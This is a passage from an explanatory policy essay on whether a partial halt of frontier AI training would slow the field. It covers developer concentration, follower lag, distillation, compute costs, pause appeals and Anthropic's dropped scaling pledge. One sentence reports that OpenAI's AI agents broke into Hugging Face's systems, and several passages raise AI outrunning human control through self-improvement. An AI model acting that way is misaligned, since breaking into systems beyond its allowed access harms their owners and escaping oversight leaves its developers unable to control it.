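# Concentration of frontier AI development and whether a porous halt still slows progress

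## What a porous halt is and why the number of leading developers matters

A porous halt is a stop to the training of the most capable AI models that covers some developers, usually the leaders, while others continue. It would result if one company stopped out of caution, if one country passed a law, or if an agreement reached only the largest projects. Campaigners who want AI to slow down generally ask for a halt that every serious developer joins at the same time. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether a porous halt would slow the field at all, which is a separate question from whether a slowdown would be good.

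The question is hard because there are few leading developers. *Leading AI companies*, Epoch AI's collection of data on the industry, describes the builders of the world's most powerful systems as "a handful of companies and research labs". Losing five of a hundred equally strong organisations would hardly slow progress, but losing five that do most of the work of advancing AI might. A *frontier developer*, or *leader*, is an organisation whose best models are at or very near the highest capability reached anywhere. A *follower* also trains capable models but reaches a given level after the leaders do. OpenAI and Anthropic, both American, are leaders. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, are followers.

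### How developers make a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a model into stages. Developers first collect and clean a vast amount of data, much of it text and images from the internet. In *pre-training*, they run this data through a neural network, a web of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between units (the *weights*, or parameters) whenever the model makes a mistake. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In *post-training*, developers refine the model by training it further on selected data, or by rewarding it for outputs that human raters prefer or that a computer can check, such as correct mathematics. Post-training needs less *compute*, the computing power used to research, train and run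 AI models, but a great deal of human labour.

Before any of this, the developer has to find out which recipe works. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the routine at one leading company, where researchers design an improvement, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour, and merge successful improvements into a core training run. A failure at any step can delay the whole cycle.

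Developers spend more on the research leading up to a final training run than on the run itself. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with 9.6% going to the final training runs of models it released. Over a comparable period, MiniMax spent $141 million, with 22.6% going to final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, with 12.3% going to final runs. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data and unreleased models. Final runs would account for a larger share of the actual calculations than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

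Engineers give the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Denain and Wu turn that into dollars with a simple formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. Suppose a run needs 10²⁵ FLOP and uses the Nvidia chip they assume, which peaks at just under 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, the run would take about 11 million chip-hours and cost about $22 million. Ten thousand chips would finish it in about 47 days. Across their full ranges for pre-training (15% to 35% utilisation and $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour), the cost would be between $12 million and $56 million.

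Leading developers spend far more than that in total. The Safety Report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI, working from press reports of Anthropic's projections, estimated the company's total expenses for 2025 at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure of all kinds, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

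Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure a stock of them in *H100-equivalents* (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total processing speed. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI counts them as 2 million H100e, or about 2.5 H100s per chip.

### Measuring concentration and distance

Economists often summarise the concentration of a market with the *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in it. It runs from near 0, for many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a single firm. Two invented markets show how it works:

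- Four firms with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%: 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.
- Ten firms with 10% each: 10 × 100 = 1,000.

Squaring the shares gives large firms most of the weight, so the biggest firm in the four-firm market contributes more than half of the points. The index can be calculated from shares of chips, money or researchers as well as sales, and AI may be much more concentrated by one measure than another. The index describes a market at one moment and doesn't show how soon the 10% firm could do what the 40% firm does.

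The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is Epoch AI's single scale of model ability, estimated from many benchmarks. It lets analysts express a follower's distance from the leaders in months. The *backward-looking lag* is how long ago the leaders reached the follower's current level. The *forward-looking lag* is how long the follower will need to reach the leaders' current level. If a follower's best model today scores what the leaders' models scored six months ago, its backward-looking lag is six months. Its forward-looking lag is also six months if it improves as fast as the leaders did, but twelve months if it improves at half their speed. If every leader stopped tomorrow, the highest capability in the world would stay where it is for the length of the forward-looking lag, which is the harder of the two to know.

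Followers do not have to invent everything they use. AI advances partly through *algorithmic progress*, meaning better methods that reach a given capability with less compute, and Denain and Wu point out that these ideas spread through publications and rumours. Some developers also release *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone with enough hardware can run or modify them. A follower can also use *distillation*, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Safety Report describes researchers who improved a model this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot directly push the frontier forward because it needs a stronger model to exist already.

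If followers do borrow this much, they should be able to skip many experiments and put a larger share of their compute into final runs. Denain and Wu tested this prediction. MiniMax's share fits it, but a single video model accounts for much of that share, and without that model it drops to about 12%. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers three companies and has wide margins of error.

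### Three halts that leak in different places

In a single-company halt, one leader stops and its rivals do not. The remaining leaders are by definition at or very near the same level, so they have hardly any lag to make up, and the frontier keeps advancing with one fewer contributor. The field loses that company's ideas and whatever pressure it put on the others. The company's customers and staff can move to a comparable rival.

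A US-wide halt stops every American leader at once. The developers who continue are then mostly followers, many of them Chinese, so it matters how many months they trail the halted companies. National borders also matter because they may limit *displacement*, the movement of chips, money or researchers from halted developers to those still training. Displacement is easy to picture between two companies in the same country. SpaceX, for instance, already rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI, and if it lost one of them as a customer it could look for another. It is much less obvious that the same capacity would end up serving a developer in China.

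A threshold halt applies to every developer above a certain size, in any country, and exempts smaller ones. The developers that continue are therefore small, which makes them the least likely to take the lead. But a threshold also gives developers a reason to work around it. If the rule counts only the FLOP of a final training run, experiments remain legal, and costs other than final training runs made up most of the research spending at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. A developer can stay just under the threshold and rely on algorithmic progress to do more with the same compute.

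Whether a porous halt slows progress may therefore depend on whether one company stops or all the leaders do. Evidence that one company's absence would change little is weak evidence that the absence of all the leaders together would also change little.

### Two appeals to slow down

The best-known call for a halt is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published on 22 March 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. The letter has 31,810 signatures, including those of the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No laboratory followed it, and Future of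 Being Human's *Responsible innovation and AI acceleration* (2025) describes it as "widely ignored".

The signers wanted everyone who mattered to join, but their proposal was in effect a threshold halt, since work on anything up to the level of GPT-4 could continue. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's staff defended the proposal by pointing to how concentrated development was. They wrote that the call addressed "a very small pool of actors", suggested that a limit on training computation could mark the boundary, and answered the worry about other countries by asserting that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. They were in effect claiming that everybody outside the pool had a forward-looking lag of more than six months, but they gave no measurement to support this.

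Employees of the leading developers published the second appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July 2026. It had 1,171 signatures in its first days, and the software developer and blogger Willison gives a later count of 1,324. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. The signers write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that society may need "the option to buy time". They say the world today "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They ask only that the US government support an international effort to create such tools.

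Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, found that "they don't want a pause" but do want to be able to have one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Anthropic had similarly argued in June for an option to slow or pause development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Amodei went further in September with an essay urging companies to slow down, and major developers backed his call (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*).

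The signers cite competition as their reason for not simply stopping. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the laboratories might be safer if they slowed together, but any one that slows alone risks defeat. This argument explains why a company that stops could lose its position to a rival, but it leaves open whether the field would move more slowly without that company.

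### The argument in four steps

The case for thinking that a porous halt would slow progress runs as follows.

1. Few organisations advance the frontier. The evidence is in *How concentrated frontier models, computing power, money and researchers are*.
2. Others cannot quickly replace them. Two sections test this: *Whether chips, money and researchers would move to developers still training* and *How far behind the followers are and how much delay that implies*.
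3. The others' own progress partly depends on the leaders. See *How much the followers' progress comes from the leaders* and *Where new training methods come from and what it takes to develop them*.
4. So stopping the leaders slows the field. *What happened when leaders of a field stopped* looks for precedents, and *What the evidence supports* weighs the whole chain.

Step 1 proves little on its own, because an industry can have only three producers and still have a dozen firms ready to replace any that closes. Step 2 depends on how quickly followers could replace the leaders relative to the length of the halt. If followers need nine months to reach the leaders' level, they cannot replace them at all during a six-month pause, but in a five-year halt the nine months are a modest delay at the start. Step 3 matters more the longer the halt lasts. Followers could rely for a while on methods and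 models that the leaders had already released, but after that they would have to pay for their own exploration, which took 90% of the budget at OpenAI.

The usual reply is that developers a few months behind would take the leaders' place. This is an objection to step 2, and it can be correct even if step 1 is entirely right.

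## The argument that stopping the leaders slows everyone

The argument that a porous halt would slow the whole field rests on the claim that followers owe much of their speed to the leaders. A developer can close a gap quickly by copying. If the leaders stop, it may still catch up, but after that it has to make its own advances with fewer chips, less money and no stronger model to learn from. Several people made versions of this argument during 2026. None of them holds it with much confidence, and one does not want AI to slow down at all.

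### Could the United States slow the world alone?

The most direct version of this argument is mtslive's *America First*, a 2026 Substack essay about the *Pacing the Frontier* statement. People who worry about China often say that the US cannot slow down without a treaty because China would overtake it. Some of them also say that Chinese models have improved by borrowing from public American ones. mtslive points out that these claims seem to conflict. If Chinese progress depends on American progress, slowing American models might slow the world without any treaty. Chinese developers may be racing to keep up, but that would not mean they could take over.

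Anthropic holds something close to both claims. In its paper on AI leadership in 2028, it argues that democracies can establish a commanding lead if policymakers tighten controls on advanced compute, disrupt Chinese distillation of American models and speed up adoption. Yet on 6 December 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the American industry should not pause unless China did too, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026). The two positions are consistent if China's progress depends partly, but not entirely, on American models. A follower that got half its speed from copying would slow down if the leader halted, but it would eventually pass the leader.

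The argument depends on how much of each non-American release relies on the public capabilities of American models, and mtslive admits to having little evidence beyond "a few interesting tweets". One is a rough estimate of this share by Gavin Leech, an independent AI researcher, who posted it after the Chinese company Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3. mtslive does not know how confident Leech is in the numbers. mtslive also grants that Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques that American ones now rely on, and calls the whole argument speculation that is not "particularly empirically grounded". Measuring this share for each release would provide the missing evidence. mtslive supports building the tools for a global slowdown, but not starting one immediately.

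mtslive notes that American companies could slow their public releases of new capabilities without slowing their internal work nearly as much, and so keep their lead. That might well hold the followers back, but it would not halt frontier training, and the highest capability anywhere would keep rising inside the companies.

### Could one company start a slowdown?

Some people have urged Anthropic to stop by itself. They propose that it announce a pause of about three months in developing new capabilities, move all its resources to safety research, let outsiders verify the pause, and ask its rivals to join. According to these advocates, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both said something like "we would stop if the others did", so they expect the pause to put great pressure on both companies. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers might carry on, but the advocates doubt that these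 could catch up much in that time. They also expect governments to pay attention, and point out that after Anthropic held back its Mythos model in 2026, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity office called for a German AI safety institute.

The advocates call this highly speculative. Their critics reply that a company can make such an announcement only once, and that it would be very unlikely to set off a global pause. The reasoning also has a gap. If Anthropic stopped alone, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would take its place at the frontier, so the weakness of Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers matters only if OpenAI and Google DeepMind also stop.

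In June 2026 Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, made a narrower suggestion, quoted in Willison (2026), that the laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everybody else should have access to it. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," Howard wrote. His reasoning is that AI now does a good deal of AI research, so whoever has the best model also has the best research assistant.

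The definition limits progress less than Howard suggests. The frontier stays still only until a runner-up, using the best model, builds a better one. That company then has to stop using its own model, and the previous leader may start using it. Where several developers are close together, the lead could change every few months, and the frontier would advance each time. The top laboratory could also keep improving its model with human researchers and older systems. Howard himself does not want a slowdown. He would rather give as many people as possible access to this kind of research, and he was telling companies that claim to favour slowing down what they would have to do to be consistent.

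### Chips as leverage

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, thinks the hardware behind AI gives significant leverage to anyone trying to restrain its development. The supply chain for the best chips depends on a handful of companies, such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, and TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. The chips are specialised, and the data centres that house them are large and use a lot of power, so they are hard to hide. In a porous halt, governments that control the supply could refuse new chips to the developers who carry on.

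Carlsmith expects much less from one actor stopping alone. A leader can "burn" its lead by slowing down until the others catch up, but this delays progress only by the length of the lead. If it drops out for good, the others stay in the race. His point about leverage concerns governments acting together, and he is moderately hopeful about that. He guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody would build the most dangerous systems.

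He doubts that it could hold for decades, because followers can substitute better methods for chips. He takes an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every 8 months. If the leader has paused, a developer with a fraction *s* of its compute needs log₂(1/*s*) halvings to match it:

months to parity = 8 × log₂(1/*s*)

With 10% of the leader's compute, that comes to about 27 months, and with 1%, about 53 months. The estimate of the halving time ranges from 5 to 14 months, so the 10% figure could be anywhere from 17 to 47 months.

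The formula assumes that methods keep improving at the old rate after the leaders stop. Under that assumption even a small developer has an arrival date, which seems to support the other side. Carlsmith expects the rate to fall if a pause significantly reduces the total work on capabilities and the compute available for experiments. If the halving time doubled to 16 months, the developer with 10% would need 53 months instead of 27. He notes that AI systems that automate research could instead raise the rate, and he counts algorithmic progress among his biggest uncertainties about whether restraint would work.

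### Four mechanisms and what each would have to show

These writers rely on different mechanisms, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others. A halt could slow the field because:

- the leaders' research does not happen;
- followers have nothing new to copy;
- investment in AI falls;
- other developers decide to stop as well.

Howard and Carlsmith both have in mind the research that would be lost if the leaders stopped. For that loss to slow everyone, the leaders would have to be finding a large share of the new methods, nobody else could be likely to find them soon, and the halted researchers and chips could not carry on under another employer. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026), of the research organisation Forethought, gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute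 of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times faster at equal capability, so speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. On these figures, a Chinese developer that inherited the frontier would advance at a little over half the American speed, even with equally good models.

Parrack proposes running research below its maximum speed rather than stopping it. He thinks this may set the US back little or not at all, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If he is right, a leader would have to stop its research, not just slow it, to slow the rest of the field in this way.

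*America First* argues that stopping the leaders slows everyone because followers lose material to copy. This holds only if followers get a large part of their progress from the leaders' public models and could not cheaply replace it. Both conditions are disputed. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, holds that distillation gives Chinese developers faster and larger gains than they would make alone, while a writer at War on the Rocks expects that cutting it off would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that developers distill mostly because copying a model is vastly cheaper than paying human experts, and China has plenty of those experts.

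The effect of stopping only the leaders depends heavily on the fraction *d* of the followers' speed that comes from copying them and would vanish when they stop. This is the proportion that mtslive wants somebody to measure. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security. If the followers have been advancing as fast as the leaders, they would reach the leaders' old level after 7 ÷ (1 − *d*) months, which is about 9 months if *d* is a quarter, 14 if it is a half, and 28 if it is three quarters. After that, the frontier would advance at 1 − *d* times its former pace.

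In practice, the followers would probably catch up faster than this, because they could still copy the halted models unless the owners withdrew them. They would feel the full effect of the loss only once they had caught up and had no better models to learn from.

If the leaders cut their orders for compute, suppliers might build fewer factories and data centres, leaving fewer chips for followers to buy later. This would slow the field only if the money left AI instead of moving to the developers still training, and if the shortage outweighed the cheap second-hand capacity that followers could get in the meantime. None of these writers makes the case in any detail. The people who want Anthropic to pause unilaterally suggest the opposite, that some investors might take the company more seriously for it. Companies could also keep selling their existing models during a halt to training, as Parrack's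 version of pacing assumes.

**Imitation.** The halt becomes less porous, and so slows the field, if other developers stop because the first one did and enough of them stay stopped. Carlsmith explains why this is at least possible, using an invented race between two countries to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If your country builds it first, the risk of human extinction is 50%. If the rival does, it is 60%. If neither rushes, it is 10%. If the rival rushes, you do better to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, and a better position in the surviving world may not be worth that. Each side wants to match the other, which game theorists call a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, the comparison that Axios used, each side races regardless of what the other does.

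Carlsmith does not claim that the real incentives are this favourable, and he adds that a government that thought the risks imaginary would race regardless. So far the evidence is mostly of verbal agreement. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, recounts that in January 2026 Amodei thought slowing down was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. By September he was calling for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him the same day. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that pacing does not mean halting training, and the one step Anthropic took alone was to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Limits on the pace itself depend on coordination, first among companies in democracies and then among governments. Anthropic has also said it expects that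 it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, but if every leader promises only this, one of them still has to act first.

Imitation looks least likely in China. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, answered the American appeals at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026 by saying "Development is paramount". Amodei put the chances of China joining a global pause at "very low", though he thought it worth trying. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the US must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. China would then be bargaining under pressure rather than following an American example.

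### Fewness also makes agreement easier

People sometimes conflate the argument above with another one, that having so few leaders makes it easier to get them all to stop. A pact among five companies needs fewer signatures and inspectors than a pact among fifty, and the chip supply chain Carlsmith describes gives governments a place to enforce it. This is a reason to think that a complete halt is achievable, but it has no bearing on how fast developers left out of a halt would advance. Someone could accept it and still believe that a halt with one serious gap would achieve nothing.

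The legal obstacle to a joint pause remains even if only a few companies lead. According to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, American courts might treat a formal agreement among rivals to pause as an illegal restriction of output whatever its purpose, whereas a company that stops on its own runs little antitrust risk.

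## The argument that others take the leaders' place

Most people who doubt that a porous halt would slow AI think somebody else would carry on. In its strongest form, the argument is that the leading American companies are at most a few months apart, so if one stops, another already has a model about as good and can take over its customers and some of its staff. If they all stop, Chinese developers can take their place, because they are less than a year behind and have capable researchers of their own. Most progress comes from scaling up known methods and fixing what breaks, which any well-funded team can do. On this view, the halt delays progress by only a few months, after which a developer that was not worried enough to stop takes the lead.

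This argument contains two claims. The *pace claim* is that the field would move about as fast without the halted developers. The *leadership claim* is that less careful developers would take the lead. People often conflate the two, and much of the evidence they cite supports only the leadership claim.

### Anthropic's case against pausing alone

Anthropic would like to have the option of a joint pause, and it has published the most careful argument against pausing alone. In *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, discuss recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and develops its own successor without human help. They think this is not inevitable but could arrive before most institutions are ready. They write that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much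 less" than a joint pause because "it would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation they want. They add that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only lets the least cautious developers catch up.

Favaro and Clark also write that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to agree to stop under the same conditions. Each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped, and together they would have to settle what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Checking may be the hardest part, because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and anyone who secretly continued could take the lead. Countries have verified arms agreements, such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, but Favaro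 and Clark point out that these verification systems took decades to build.

These conditions do not seem to require everyone to stop. Developers well behind the frontier could keep training, so the pause that Anthropic calls meaningful may be a porous halt, though much less porous than a pause by Anthropic alone. The company wants assurance that no bad actor could use the pause to secretly get ahead. Still, it could hardly call such a pause meaningful if it thought followers would immediately take the leaders' place.

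Press coverage overstated the argument. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Anthropic conceded that a lone pause would end up "shifting the frontier rather than slowing it". Favaro and Clark had written about who would lead and about deliberation, but not about whether the field would slow down.

They come closer to the pace claim when they explain how AI improves. Big new ideas arrive years apart, they write, and in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. They conclude that large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources. If so, a rival with similar tools and resources could do the same work. But the leaders have better tools than most. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos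 Preview model as with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. The company that has such a model benefits first, and Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview generally when it announced it in April. Another leader may have a comparable model, but a follower probably doesn't.

### How the two claims come apart

Suppose that every American leader stops for two years. Chinese developers start seven months behind, which is their average lag since 2023, and research speed grows with the square root of compute, as in Parrack's estimate. Let *v* be the Chinese developers' speed as a fraction of the leaders' old speed. After *t* months, once they have caught up, the frontier has advanced by this many months' worth of progress at the old rate:

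frontier progress = *v* × *t* − 7

The first row of the table uses Parrack's estimate of the compute gap. The other rows cover cases where the Chinese developer doubles its compute or matches what the halted leader had.

| Chinese developer's compute, as a share of the halted leader's | Speed (*v*) | Month in which it takes the lead | Frontier progress after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% (Parrack's estimate) | 0.53 | 13 | about 6 months' worth |
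| 57% (doubled) | 0.76 | 9 | about 11 months' worth |
| 100% | 1.00 | 7 | 17 months' worth |

Without a halt, the frontier would have advanced by 24 months of progress. The lead passes to China in every row, so the leadership claim is true throughout if Chinese developers are less careful. The pace claim is badly wrong in the first row, where the field makes about a quarter of the progress it would have made without a halt. It is nearly right in the last row, where the field loses seven months once and then moves at its old speed.

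The figures are illustrative. They assume each developer's speed stays constant, and they leave out copying, which would speed followers up only until they caught up. But they show that AI could advance much more slowly even if China took the lead.

The worry that followers will catch up implies some slowing. A follower that was not already gaining on the leaders can catch up only because they have stopped or slowed down, and until it catches up, the frontier moves more slowly than before or not at all. Anyone who expects the least cautious developers to need a year to catch up is also predicting a year of delay.

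A halt can also fail to slow progress much without putting a less careful company in the lead. If two equally careful companies are level and one stops, the other may advance the frontier almost as fast as before.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, once committed it to train a new system only if it could be sure beforehand that its safeguards would be good enough. This could have forced the company to stop alone. Anthropic removed the commitment in February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said the company felt that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training models while competitors pressed ahead. The new policy commits Anthropic to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts.

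Anthropic described the change as a pragmatic response to a new political and competitive landscape and denied giving in to market pressure. Quartz (2026) describes the company's reason more specifically, as a regulatory climate that had come to favour national competitiveness over precaution. Neither explanation includes an estimate of how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic. Kaplan was talking about whether stopping would help, and a pause could slow the field slightly without helping anyone.

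When only one company halts, though, the pace claim is probably close to true. If that company is two months ahead of the runner-up, and the runner-up keeps improving at the same rate, the frontier stands still for two months. If the company is level with its rivals or behind them, the frontier doesn't stop at all, but the field still loses that company's contribution.

Anthropic has since delayed a model on its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that it put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic also plans an experimental 14-day wait before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial"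 because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". He was describing the delay's effect on Anthropic. The closer its rivals are, the more a six-week delay threatens its rank and the less it slows the frontier.

OpenAI's experience suggests that a leader can delay briefly without losing its place. The company paused training after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI said in August it would slow development of its Astra model over cybersecurity concerns. The company still released Astra in early September, to great acclaim. This is weak evidence about longer halts, because nobody could overtake OpenAI by much in a few weeks.

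In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also concedes a point that counts against the pace claim. He writes that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." If so, rivals should slow down somewhat when the leader drops out, though he doesn't say by how much.

### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and a reluctant Meta

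Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a slowdown with as few gaps as possible. In July 2026 he proposed an American standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch. If it uncovered major risks, the frontier laboratories could coordinate a slowdown, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. His rules would cover all frontier-class models, open or closed, "no matter their country of origin" (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Hassabis said the details needed work but the direction was correct.

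OpenAI's position is similar. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company would advocate international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop", even if that slowed its own models. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that pacing does not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". He accepted that safety measures have significant costs and said that American competitive pressure could never justify recklessness. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports these remarks.

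Neither company argues that a halt with gaps would leave the pace of progress unchanged. They want a joint slowdown because it would keep each of them from falling behind, and a company can worry about that whether or not the field as a whole would slow.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta gives them a concrete reason to worry, because he rejects a coordinated slowdown and thinks each laboratory should make its own technology safe, at whatever pace that requires. Huamani also quotes Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to much of the industry, saying that market forces are already enough and no new laws are needed. A voluntary pact between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind might therefore leave out Meta, which is far richer than most followers. Meta would be a more plausible replacement for the halted companies than a small start-up, and no national border would stop it from buying their spare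 chips or hiring their staff.

### Slowing only the leading laboratories

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who would slow AI down if they could. They argue that a slowdown is probably harmful on balance if it isn't global, if it ends too early or if developers can evade it. They say the same of a slowdown that works as intended but affects only the leading laboratories, which they consider more cautious than those behind.

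People who make this argument say that if the leaders stop, more companies end up near the front, which makes competition fiercer and later agreement harder, and that the companies gaining ground are the less cautious ones. They also point to a *compute overhang*. Chip factories keep producing during a halt, so when it ends, developers can jump to a much larger training run than they could have made before. Progress then comes in a burst that cancels part of the delay.

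An overhang could cancel much of the delay from a short halt. It would cancel less if developers cut their chip orders during the halt, and a bigger final training run can't replace all the experiments that nobody did in the meantime. The objection also applies only to a halt that ends.

Defenders of a pause replied that the leaders were so far ahead that a few more competitors would hardly matter. The critics answered that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had only a small lead over companies such as Meta. The size of that lead affects both who leads and how fast the frontier advances, because a longer lead delays both the follower's arrival at the frontier and the frontier's next advance.

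Carlsmith, who is moderately hopeful about governments acting together, shares some of these concerns. He warns in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that restraint can do more harm than good if it unwisely gives ground to authoritarian governments. He worries just as much that international restraint, if it works too well, might concentrate power and centralise AI development.

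### When every American leader stops

Kaplan's reason for dropping the pledge does not apply to a US-wide halt. The competitors he mentioned were free to continue, but such a halt would stop most of the strongest ones too. Opponents therefore have to base their argument on China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). His objection rests on the leadership claim alone. He could accept every figure in the first row of the table and still oppose the halt, because China takes the lead in month 13.

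Amodei came closer to the pace claim in January, before he changed his mind about slowing down. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the formula for powerful AI is "incredibly simple" and almost emerges by itself from the right combination of data and raw computation. If that is right, followers still need computation but not the leaders' ideas. Amodei wants the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China, which would make it harder for Chinese developers to replace American developers.

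In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Gordon Goldstein (2026) says that a global pause is out of reach without Beijing, and criticises Favaro and Clark for never mentioning China. He believes that America's advantage comes primarily from better access to compute, and may not last because China is determined to erase it. If he is right about the source of that advantage, Chinese developers left in the lead today would have less compute than the companies they replaced, and would probably move more slowly. That difference in speed would shrink as China's chip supply improved.

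The most sweeping objection is that a moratorium works only if every government and every firm in the computer industry obeys it. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, makes this objection in *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026). It argues that each state and business would have a strong incentive to defect, and that the others could not force a sufficiently powerful government to comply even if they caught it defecting. These are good reasons to expect any halt to be porous. But how much a porous halt would slow progress depends on what the defectors can do with their compute, money and people, which the group does not estimate.

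## How concentrated frontier models, computing power, money and researchers are

Developers who kept training through a porous halt would rely on the compute, money and people they already had or could obtain. How those resources compare with the halted companies' depends on the measure. Three companies have set nearly every capability record since 2023, but at least thirteen have trained very large models, and the five American developers with the most compute together probably use less than half of the world's supply.

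### Large training runs

The easiest measure is the number of models trained with more than a fixed number of FLOP, and some laws use such a threshold. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks", according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI searched recent releases, benchmark leaderboards and download figures and found 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that threshold.

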